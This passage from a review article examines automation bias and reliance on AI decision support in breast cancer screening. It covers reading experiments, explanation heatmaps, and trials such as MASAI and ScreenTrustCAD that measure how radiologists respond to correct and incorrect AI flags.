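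The calculation assumes that readers would react to a wrong suggestion the same way however rare it was, but they might well become less watchful if they hardly ever saw one. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, raises a related worry in an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. She writes that readers who are used to a system that performs well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of its own cases.

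A low overall error rate can also hide missed cancers. Suppose that six of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. A model that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time but would miss every cancer. The useful figure for screening is therefore how often readers detect the cancers that a model misses.

### Cancers that a real model missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham measured this with ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's detection system, again with a cut-off of 10 for its marks. The researchers deliberately included many of the system's failures. The set contained 26 cancers the system had found, 14 it had missed, 14 false alarms and six normal mammograms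 it had correctly left unmarked.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the system to 39% (five or six) with it.

On the 14 mammograms with false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39% when the system marked something harmless rather than nothing. It would have fallen if readers had simply obeyed the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which the system placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers chose to recall the woman when they worked alone, but only two did so with the system. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

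Another possible explanation for both results is that the system made the readers more reluctant to recall women in general, which would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Because everyone read without AI first, some of the change could also have come from seeing the cases a second time. A second group that read with AI first would have helped to separate these possibilities.

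Taib's team recommends that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Lower thresholds would reduce misses but also produce more marks, which slow readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

Whether such a system does harm overall depends on how many cancers it misses and how much it helps readers find the others. If it misses a share m of the cancers and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those, their sensitivity on the others has to rise by 32 × m / (1 − m) points to compensate. That is 3.6 points for a system that misses one cancer in ten, and eight for one that misses one in five. In a programme with six detectable cancers per 1,000 women, a system that missed one in five would overlook 1.2 of them. Readers would then miss about 0.4 more of those cancers per 1,000 women,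 or one for every 2,600 women screened. These figures assume that the effect is as large as the Nottingham estimate, which is based on only ten readers and 14 missed cancers.

Experiments that leave a real model's errors at their natural frequency tend to find a modest benefit. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half with cancer, first without AI and then with a commercial system that showed heatmaps and risk scores. Sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior trainees and from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior trainees, without a loss of specificity. Consultants' sensitivity rose by two points, which could be chance. None of the gains in AUC was statistically significant, so the evidence for better overall accuracy is weaker than the sensitivity gains alone would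 suggest. The system alone had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for the trainees, and using it closed only part of that gap.

### Where readers look

The Nottingham researchers also tracked the readers' eyes to measure fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the cancers that the system had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the system and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the system and 0.56 without it. Hall reports that the readers' fixation behaviour did not change when the system was right.

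The eye-tracking recordings suggest that the readers searched less, and Taib and his co-authors attribute the missed lesions to this reduced effort. But the differences are small. In a 25-second reading, a difference of 0.03 fixations per second comes to less than one fixation, and it is hard to believe that this alone made the readers miss almost half of the cancers they had found before. Many of them may have looked straight at a cancer and then deferred to the software. Average fixation rates cannot distinguish these cases from cancers that nobody looked at. That would take a record of whether the reader's gaze reached the lesion in each reading.

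*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking experiment, found a similar shift and described it as an improvement. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. Their average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly differ (Radiological Society of North America, 2025). Concentrating on the marked areas is efficient when the cancer lies inside one, but it takes time away from the right place when the cancer lies elsewhere.

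Readers also adjust how long they look at an examination according to the model's score. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, a study of tomosynthesis, AI support shortened the average reading from 41 to 36 seconds. Reading time fell most, by 30%, for the examinations with the lowest scores. Most women with these scores are healthy, so this is a sensible place to save time, but readers will also spend the least time on any cancer that the model has scored very low.

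### A worklist full of cancer

Cancer was far more common in all these experiments than in screening, and this alone changes how radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, double reading and consensus had led to recall for 61% of the women with cancer, with a specificity of 98%. When three other radiologists repeated this procedure on the same images, without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer, with a specificity of 67%.

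Nobody had told the three readers how many cancers to expect. The researchers think the readers gradually noticed how many there were and became more willing to recall women. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which probably explains some of the false alarms. A screening programme with a specificity of 67% would wrongly recall about 330 of every 1,000 women, which is too many to be workable in practice.

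The three radiologists then read the mammograms again with Lunit's software, set to a threshold that matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the software and found 16 that they had missed without it, so they found 23 fewer overall. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

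Across the two reading positions, radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. Most of the changes were to images the radiologist had found only mildly suspicious. Radiologists dismissed calcifications less readily than subtle signs such as architectural distortion, where tissue looks pulled out of shape.

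Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that automation bias comes in two forms. One is a shift towards the model's threshold, so that missed cancers and false alarms move in opposite directions. The other is an increase in mistakes of any kind because readers follow wrong advice. The first could be useful, since a programme could set the model's threshold to make its readers more alike, or more cautious where risk is low. The Nottingham results, which came from the same company's software, look partly like the first form. In Singapore, the trainees started out missing over 40% of the cancers, with few false alarms, and the software moved them towards finding more. A model's effect on a reader seems to depend a good deal on how readily she recalled women before using it.

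This makes it risky to apply laboratory results to screening. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss targets more often when targets are rarer. Radiologists in the clinic are therefore likely to miss some cancers because cancers are rare, a problem that a cancer-rich test set largely removes. In the Nottingham set, the software had found 26 cancers and raised 14 false alarms, so a mark was usually right. In screening, most marks are false, so readers may learn to ignore them.

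The planted error rates are also artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits Dratsch's experiment with a strong within-reader comparison but warns against applying its figures to practice, because readers were responding to supposed advice from a simulated system. The online experiment was further limited because participants used their own screens, which can hide fine calcifications, and more than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

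No patient's care depended on the readings in any of these studies, so wrongly dismissing a mark or recalling a healthy woman harmed no one. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Some participants may have taken less care than they would at work, and some may have recalled more women because a false alarm had no consequences.

### Whether readers open an explanation

Explaining the advice is a common proposal for reducing over-reliance on it. An experiment can show whether clinicians look at the explanations and whether this helps them catch mistakes, but not whether they are entitled to reasons.

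Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested both wrong advice and added explanations. One group of radiologists saw only the suggested category, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a chart of case attributes. The chart showed how far each of several features, such as the shape and margin of a lesion or the woman's age, had supposedly pushed the suggestion towards benign or malignant. The three groups made about the same number of errors, with no significant difference.

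The experiment logged every click, so it directly measured how often radiologists chose to look at the explanations. When a heatmap was available, they opened it for 83% of the mammograms and kept it open for an average of 13% of the reading time, or around ten seconds. They looked at the attributes for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

Radiologists opened the heatmap and then the suggestion in 52% of readings. They opened the suggestion and then the heatmap in only 9%, although one would expect that order from someone who wanted to know why the system had chosen its category. This suggests that most used the heatmap to find the part of the breast that deserved attention. It fits the researchers' interpretation that experts prefer explanations that resemble what they already work with and take little effort to understand.

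The low figure for the attributes may be partly due to the design of the screen. Participants had to hover the mouse over an information field to open the chart, which closed after ten seconds. Radiologists who opened it more often were more accurate, but they may already have been more careful readers.

A senior radiologist, rather than a model, produced both explanations, drawing the heatmaps by colouring the areas most likely to be diseased and rating the attributes. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists respond to a plausible explanation, but it is weak evidence of how they respond to explanations generated by models, which are often harder to understand. A sensible-looking heatmap could also make a wrong category more believable, because it shows that the system used the right area of the image but not whether the finding belongs in category 3 or 4. The finding of no difference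 is uncertain because the groups were probably small. The 92 radiologists were divided among seven groups, four of which tested something else, and an even split would have put about 13 in each.

The other four groups all had the full set of explanations. Three of them each first watched a different video, about the strengths of medical AI, its failures or both. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly among these four groups either, so a general warning about AI does not seem to be enough to make radiologists catch particular mistakes.

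### Real heatmaps and certainty levels

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) used heatmaps from a working model. Four radiologists in Munich judged 200 suspicious lesions, 99 of them malignant, from images cropped to show only the lesion and its surroundings. The heatmaps were occlusion maps, which a program makes by covering each part of the image in turn and measuring how much the model's output changes.

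The radiologists first judged each lesion alone, then saw the heatmap, and then the model's prediction and its certainty. They could revise their answer at each step. Their accuracy was 75.0% alone, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with the prediction and certainty added. The overall gain was five or six more correct answers out of 200 for each radiologist, and it only just reached statistical significance. When radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, they were wrong 55% of the time.

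One reason is that the heatmaps did not match how radiologists look at a lesion. The model responded mostly to the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked at features such as asymmetry and distortion. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive at first but grew more comfortable with them, and three of the four considered them useful for checking the quality of the model's output.

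All four said that the certainty level affected whether they trusted a prediction. A certainty of 70 to 80%, together with a plausible heatmap, could persuade them to change their minds. But the certainty level was only the probability the model assigned to its own answer, not an independent check on it. If the model was poorly calibrated, it could show 80% and be right much less often, and the radiologist could not tell. The prediction and the certainty level also appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

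Developers are now working on better measures of certainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system presented at the RSNA's conference that shows readers how reliable the AI's interpretation of a mammogram is. The system had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of the mammograms it called negative showed no cancer. In ordinary screening, calling every mammogram negative would reach 99%, so the researchers must have tested the system on a group with many more cancers. These results measure the system's own accuracy, and it would take a reading experiment to find out whether a reliability warning makes readers less likely to follow a wrong answer.

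AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the best evidence in favour of heatmaps, an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with a model's recommended category, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers had secretly moved the recommendation up or down by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about 35% of readings without heatmaps and about 17.5% with them.

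Heatmaps made radiologists at every level of experience less likely to follow altered advice. When radiologists saw the advice before forming an opinion, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time without a heatmap and 20.0% with one. Among the most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps reduced the odds of following altered advice by about 40%, compared with about 60% in the raw figures.

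Two features of the design may have exaggerated the benefit. Everyone used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice and gaining some practice with the system. The altered recommendations also differed from a model's own mistakes. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original calculation, it could contradict the altered category, for example by highlighting nothing remarkable beside a recommendation for biopsy. When a model makes a real mistake, its recommendation and heatmap come from the same calculation, so both are likely to be misleading. An experiment that combined real errors with real heatmaps, and varied the order in which readers worked with and without heatmaps, would show how much of the benefit remains.

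In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises trainees to treat it as a prompt to look again.

### Advice before or after the reader's own opinion

In the Milan experiment, radiologists saw half of the altered recommendations before forming an opinion and the other half afterwards. The order made little difference, although one would expect radiologists who had already made up their minds to be harder to mislead. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it second. With heatmaps, the figures were 32 and 31.

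The two rates measure slightly different things. A radiologist who sees a wrong category first may agree with it because she would have chosen it anyway, whereas one who sees it after her own reading has to abandon a correct answer, which makes 33.9% the more troubling figure. Pesapane nevertheless tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection available. His data only weakly support it as a way to prevent errors. A better argument for reading first is that it leaves a record of the radiologist's own opinion, which a department can later check against outcomes.

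AI advice can also sway pathologists who have already judged a case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned previously correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not raise that rate, but it pulled the experts' estimates closer to the AI's and appeared to make the errors that came from relying on it more severe. Screening radiologists often work quickly too, so requiring them to read images before seeing the AI's advice may protect them least when they are busy.

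Readers could also choose when to see the advice. In the online experiment with the hidden suggestions, radiologists tended to open them in the second half of the time they spent on a mammogram. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers, a researcher on the 2025 eye-tracking study, said her group is comparing AI that appears as soon as the images open with AI that appears only on request.

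Pascal Baltzer, also of the Medical University of Vienna, has suggested keeping the model in the background, as AuntMinnie reported alongside Dratsch's results. A second-look alert does roughly this. It cannot lead a radiologist to drop a recall, which was by far the most common change in the Swedish experiment. But she will soon learn that no alert means the model's assessment matches hers, and she may search less carefully because she expects an alert for anything she misses. Experiments that last a few reading sessions are too short to detect such a habit.

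## Trials of AI in screen reading: who reads and who prevails

In a trial, unlike in a reading experiment, the readings determine which women are recalled, cancers are as rare as in ordinary screening, and researchers can follow the women to count missed cancers. The main trials differ in how much depends on the AI score. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. In a Spanish trial, it determined whether anyone read the mammogram at all. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD, the software was a third reader that could send a mammogram to a consensus discussion but could not recall anyone.

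These differences make an average across trials hard to interpret. A systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pools results from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and reports a 13% increase in cancer detection, but advises against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

### One reader or two

MASAI ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. The hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

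The radiologists could see the score in their worklist before they opened the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. About 1% of mammograms also carried an "extra-high" label, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them (about 255 of 655), so they made the final decision both formally and in practice.

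Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the score first to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is very rare among low-scoring mammograms should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is fairly common among high-scoring ones should help them miss fewer cancers. The reading experiments treat this same pull towards the model's score as a danger.

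Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines data from both papers with interval cancer counts from Lund University, which led the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
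| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms. Both groups had about the same number of consensus meetings, so the reduction in readings did not create extra work at that stage.

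### What non-inferiority establishes

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. No trial can prove that two rates are equal, because chance always produces some difference. Researchers therefore decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and test whether the data rule out anything worse. MASAI's margin was a 20% relative increase. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading passed the test.

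Passing makes it unlikely that the procedure raises interval cancers by more than about 18%, but it does not show that the procedure lowers them, because the confidence interval includes 1.00 and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

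The non-inferiority margin is a judgement about how large a rise in interval cancers is acceptable. A rise of 20% would have meant about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Someone who thinks that is too many to accept in return for saving radiologists' time can judge the result by its confidence interval instead of the label "non-inferior". The result also applies to the specific combination tested, which included one company's software, one make of X-ray machine, a programme that recalls few women, and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience in screening.

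The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but part of it comes from how sensitivity is calculated. With interval cancers included in the total, screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet 65 more were recorded in the AI group. If the 76 extra cancers found at screening had all been about to cause symptoms, the AI group would have had fewer than 20 interval cancers. It had 82, compared with 93 in the other group.

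Chance may account for some of this gap. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and a few might never have caused trouble. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and mostly small, and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. It is reassuring that both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers of the ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round would be better evidence that the software led to earlier diagnoses.

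### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's examination. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested two procedures in parallel on the examinations of 31,301 Spanish women. In one, two radiologists independently read every examination. In the other, examinations that Transpara rated as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

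The second procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8% and failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but mistakenly describes the rise as non-inferior. For every 1,000 women, radiologists found one more cancer and recalled seven more women. These increases came from ordinary mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same and the workload still fell by 65.5%.

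Every woman in the trial also had the standard double reading, so nobody depended on the software alone. The researchers could therefore see which cancers the software scored low but the standard readers caught. A cancer that both procedures missed would appear only in later follow-up.

A much larger set of past examinations gives some idea of how many cancers would be missed if AI decided which examinations radiologists read. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied a commercial model to 18 years of Norwegian screening. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, or 1.8%. A triage rule that left those examinations unread would have missed about one cancer for every 9,500 examinations in the full set. Two radiologists had independently found 12 of the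 107 cancers suspicious, each giving a score of 3 or more on the Norwegian five-point scale.

The same low-scoring examinations included 625 of the 1,812 that preceded an interval cancer. Leaving these 625 unread would not have changed the result at the time, since the programme had missed the cancers anyway. The other 1,187 scored above the cut-off, and radiologists with more time for fewer mammograms might find some of those cancers. Triage therefore means missing a small number of cancers that readers would have caught in exchange for a larger number that they might catch with help. However, a woman who scores below the cut-off no longer has a reader who could overrule the score.

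### An extra reader without the final word

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report on ScreenTrustCAD in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. The trial took place at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's detection system assessed each mammogram, and the radiologists saw neither each other's conclusions nor the software's. If either radiologist or the software flagged the mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists met to discuss it. They could then see the software's score and the outlines it had drawn, but they decided whether to recall the woman, whatever the score.

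Because the same images had three independent readings, the team could work out how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the software found 261, and the software alone found 246. The team had set a margin of 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists found, based on the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in an earlier study. One radiologist plus the software more than met that margin and also outperformed two radiologists. This pairing flagged 21% more mammograms than two radiologists did but led to 4% fewer recalls, because consensus discussions dismissed many of the flags.

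In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened to each flag according to who had raised it. This analysis covers 54,991 women and has lower counts than the 2023 paper, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Flagged by | Mammograms flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
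|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Two radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

The first two rows show almost equal numbers of flags, but the consensus radiologists recalled three times as many women when the only flag came from a colleague as when it came from the AI. The women recalled after a colleague's flag had cancer much less often.

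### Did the radiologists trust the software too little?

Of the recalled women who had been flagged only by the software, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists may therefore have required much stronger evidence to recall a woman when only the software had flagged her, in which case they could have recalled more of the women it flagged.

But good filtering would also produce a high PPV. If a consensus meeting recalled exactly the 19 women with cancer out of the 1,886, its PPV would be 100% and its recall rate 1%, and that would not be a sign of distrust. The PPV describes only the women whom the radiologists recalled. Whether they were too strict depends on how many of the 1,800 women whose flags they dismissed had cancer.

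If the dismissed women had cancer as often as the women recalled on one radiologist's flag, 3.4% of the 1,800, or about 62, would have had it, and the double standard would have been harmful. If only five had cancer, the radiologists would have spared nearly 1,800 healthy women a recall and missed very few cancers. The published recalls and PPVs would be the same in either case.

The two kinds of flag were also based on different information. A radiologist may flag a mammogram because the woman has reported a lump, or because something has changed since her last visit. Symptoms accounted for 17.5% of recalls in MASAI's standard group. Radiologists may rightly recall a woman with a symptom even if the images show little, which would raise the recall rate and lower the PPV. In their 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They suspect that the consensus radiologists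 were more inclined to dismiss the software's flags because they knew two colleagues had already looked at the images and found nothing.

Consensus meetings were more lenient in a German study by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The study added Transpara as an independent third reader for 15,356 women. Subtracting its results for double reading from those for triple reading leaves 861 mammograms that only the software flagged. The meetings recalled 149 of these women (17%), and ten had cancer, giving a PPV of 6.7%, compared with 22% in Stockholm.

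Yet the German team found 12 cancers per 1,000 such flags and the Stockholm team found ten. The German team recalled nearly four times as large a share but found hardly any more cancers, which suggests that the stricter radiologists in Stockholm had missed few cancers that further tests could have confirmed at the time. Ten cancers are a small number, and the teams used different software and thresholds. The German women also had more cancer overall, which should have raised the German yield further.

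The evidence for under-reliance is stronger where the software did not flag the woman. The Stockholm radiologists recalled 623 such women, whose outcomes are known because they had further tests, and 18 of them had cancer. If the radiologists had always deferred to the software, they would have spared 605 healthy women a recall and missed 18 cancers, a ratio of 34 to one. Among the women flagged by the software and one radiologist, the ratio was three to one. A programme might still think finding 18 cancers justifies 605 false alarms, but it would be accepting far more false alarms per cancer than it does elsewhere.

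There is also a medical argument against deferring to the software. Of the 13 cancers that Transpara missed in the German study, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and radiologists had caught all of them. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a slower-growing type. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that Lunit's system had missed with 11 that individual readers had missed. The cancers the software missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm for those the readers missed. In the German study, by contrast, the software was better than the average radiologist at finding small cancers. Neither study had enough cases to establish reliably which kinds of cancer the software is likely to miss.

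### What became of the dismissed flags

The best data on dismissed flags come from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed English screening with a Google model as the second reader. The study used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to settle the cases that needed arbitration, the English equivalent of a consensus discussion. They saw boxes around the areas the model marked as suspicious, but no scores. The researchers already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

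Replacing the second reader with the model made little difference to overall accuracy. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the model and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Both sensitivities were low because the count includes cancers found up to three years later. Before arbitration, the model and the first reader together flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After the arbitration meeting, the figures fell to 9% and 6%, so most of the cancers that the model might have helped detect earlier were no longer flagged.

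The next table shows how often the readers overruled the model. The numbers of flags on women with cancer are approximate because they were calculated from published percentages.

| Outcome | Flagged by the model | Overruled by readers | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Cancer found at the next screen | about 68 | 52 | 76% |
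| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The readers kept nearly all the model's flags on cancers that the original screening had found. For cancers that came to light later, they overruled the model about as often as they did for healthy women, so their judgement did almost nothing to separate these cancers from false alarms. This seems to reflect a limit on what people can see more than distrust of software. A reader who sees nothing in the area the model marked cannot tell a subtle early cancer from a mistake.

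In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, all of the model's boxes were in the wrong place, so a recall might have led doctors to examine healthy tissue. In another 20, correct and incorrect boxes appeared together. Three-quarters of the overruled cancers also came with earlier images, which readers could use for comparison but the model could not. Warren and colleagues think that some readers dismissed the flag because they saw no change since the last screen. They also think readers may not have understood why the model had recommended a recall, and they suggest showing the type of lesion and a confidence level for each box. By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the model, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications.

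Accepting every flag would have been a poor remedy. The readers overruled flags on 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without, about 25 healthy women for each one with cancer. Recalling all these women would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and some of the cancers would have been too small to confirm at the time.

Still, any gain from the model depends on readers accepting some of these flags. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell estimated how many, using 108,970 screens from Western Australia. They simulated arbitration for the 20,120 screens on which the model and a radiologist disagreed and no real arbitration had taken place. For the model and radiologist together to be nearly certain to find more cancers than the existing programme, arbitrators would have to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers in the disputed group, even if they also recalled every woman whose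 cancer the programme had found. The London readers upheld about a quarter of the model's flags on interval cancers.

Of the 2,400 flags that the London readers overruled, 3.9% were on women with cancer, and in about 2% the software had marked the right spot. If the rates were the same in Stockholm, its 1,800 dismissed flags would include about 70 on women with a later cancer, and the software would have marked the right spot in about 36 of them. The break-even figure was 62. Both estimates are rough and probably too high, because a human reader had also raised some of the London flags and the London follow-up was longer than the gap between Swedish screens. On this evidence, the Stockholm radiologists may have been somewhat too strict, but far less so than the contrast between 22% and 3.4% suggests.

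Dembrower and colleagues planned a follow-up at 23 months to look for interval cancers among the women whose flags the meetings had dismissed, which would replace this guess with a count. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* similarly leaves open whether radiologists in Germany were right when they rejected second-look alerts.

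One small study avoids the problem because every woman had a biopsy or surgery. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) examined 194 suspicious lesions (BI-RADS category 4) at a Korean clinic. Radiologists divide this category into 4A, with an expected cancer risk of 2 to 10%, and the higher-risk 4B and 4C. Of the 16 lesions rated 4A by the radiologist but given a score of 35 or more by Lunit's system, seven were malignant (44%). Of the 41 lesions rated 4B or 4C with a score below 35, eight were malignant (20%). A high score was therefore reason for more concern than a 4A rating implied, and 4B and 4C lesions still needed a biopsy when the score was low. However, because a radiologist already considered all these lesions suspicious, the study provides little evidence about AI flags on mammograms that look normal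 to radiologists.

### Individual reliance inside a whole workflow

A randomised trial such as MASAI measures the combined effect of the software, the reading rules and the radiologists' reactions, and cannot separate them. The 76 extra cancers are a net figure. They could reflect 80 cancers gained and four lost, or 120 gained and 44 lost because a radiologist read less carefully when the score was low. In the Nottingham reading experiment, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed than they did when reading without it. If something similar happened in MASAI, the benefits elsewhere outweighed it or nearly did, since interval cancers did not rise by more than the margin allowed. That result is good for the programme, but it does not show that the radiologists resisted bad advice.

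MASAI's radiologists saw the score before the images, so the trial has no record of what they would have concluded without it. They also knew which group each woman was in, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Breaking down interval cancers by score would help show whether falsely reassuring scores caused harm, because any such harm should appear among women with low scores. A stronger test would hide the score from the radiologist for a random sample of the mammograms that only one person reads, then compare interval cancers between women whose scores were hidden and those whose scores were shown.

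ScreenTrustCAD's design leaves a better record because each radiologist gave an opinion before seeing the software's. The researchers could therefore compare the two and trace what happened to every disagreement. But they could observe reliance on the software only in joint decisions by two people, either of whom might have decided differently alone. The first readings also may not have stayed fully independent. Lehnen and colleagues, whose study worked the same way, point out that radiologists learn the software's results at the consensus meeting, which may change how they read later mammograms.

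Reliance can also change during a trial. In MASAI, the AI group had 20% more cancers found than the standard group after the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. For the overall figure to rise that much, the increase among the last quarter of the women must have been more than 50%, so large that chance probably played a part. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were also learning, and perhaps trusting the software more as tests on recalled women confirmed its flags. They would get no such feedback on the low scores they accepted, because those women had no further tests.

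Healthcare in Europe reports that Sankt Göran Hospital has since begun replacing one of its two readers with the software. When only the software flags a mammogram, the consensus discussion now has one radiologist's negative opinion to weigh against the flag, instead of two as in the trial. If the radiologists had been dismissing flags out of deference to their colleagues, they should now dismiss fewer, and the hospital's recall rate may rise. Recalls fell by 4% in the trial, but the second radiologist's opinion was still available in those discussions.

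## Records of routine use: second looks in Germany and the United States

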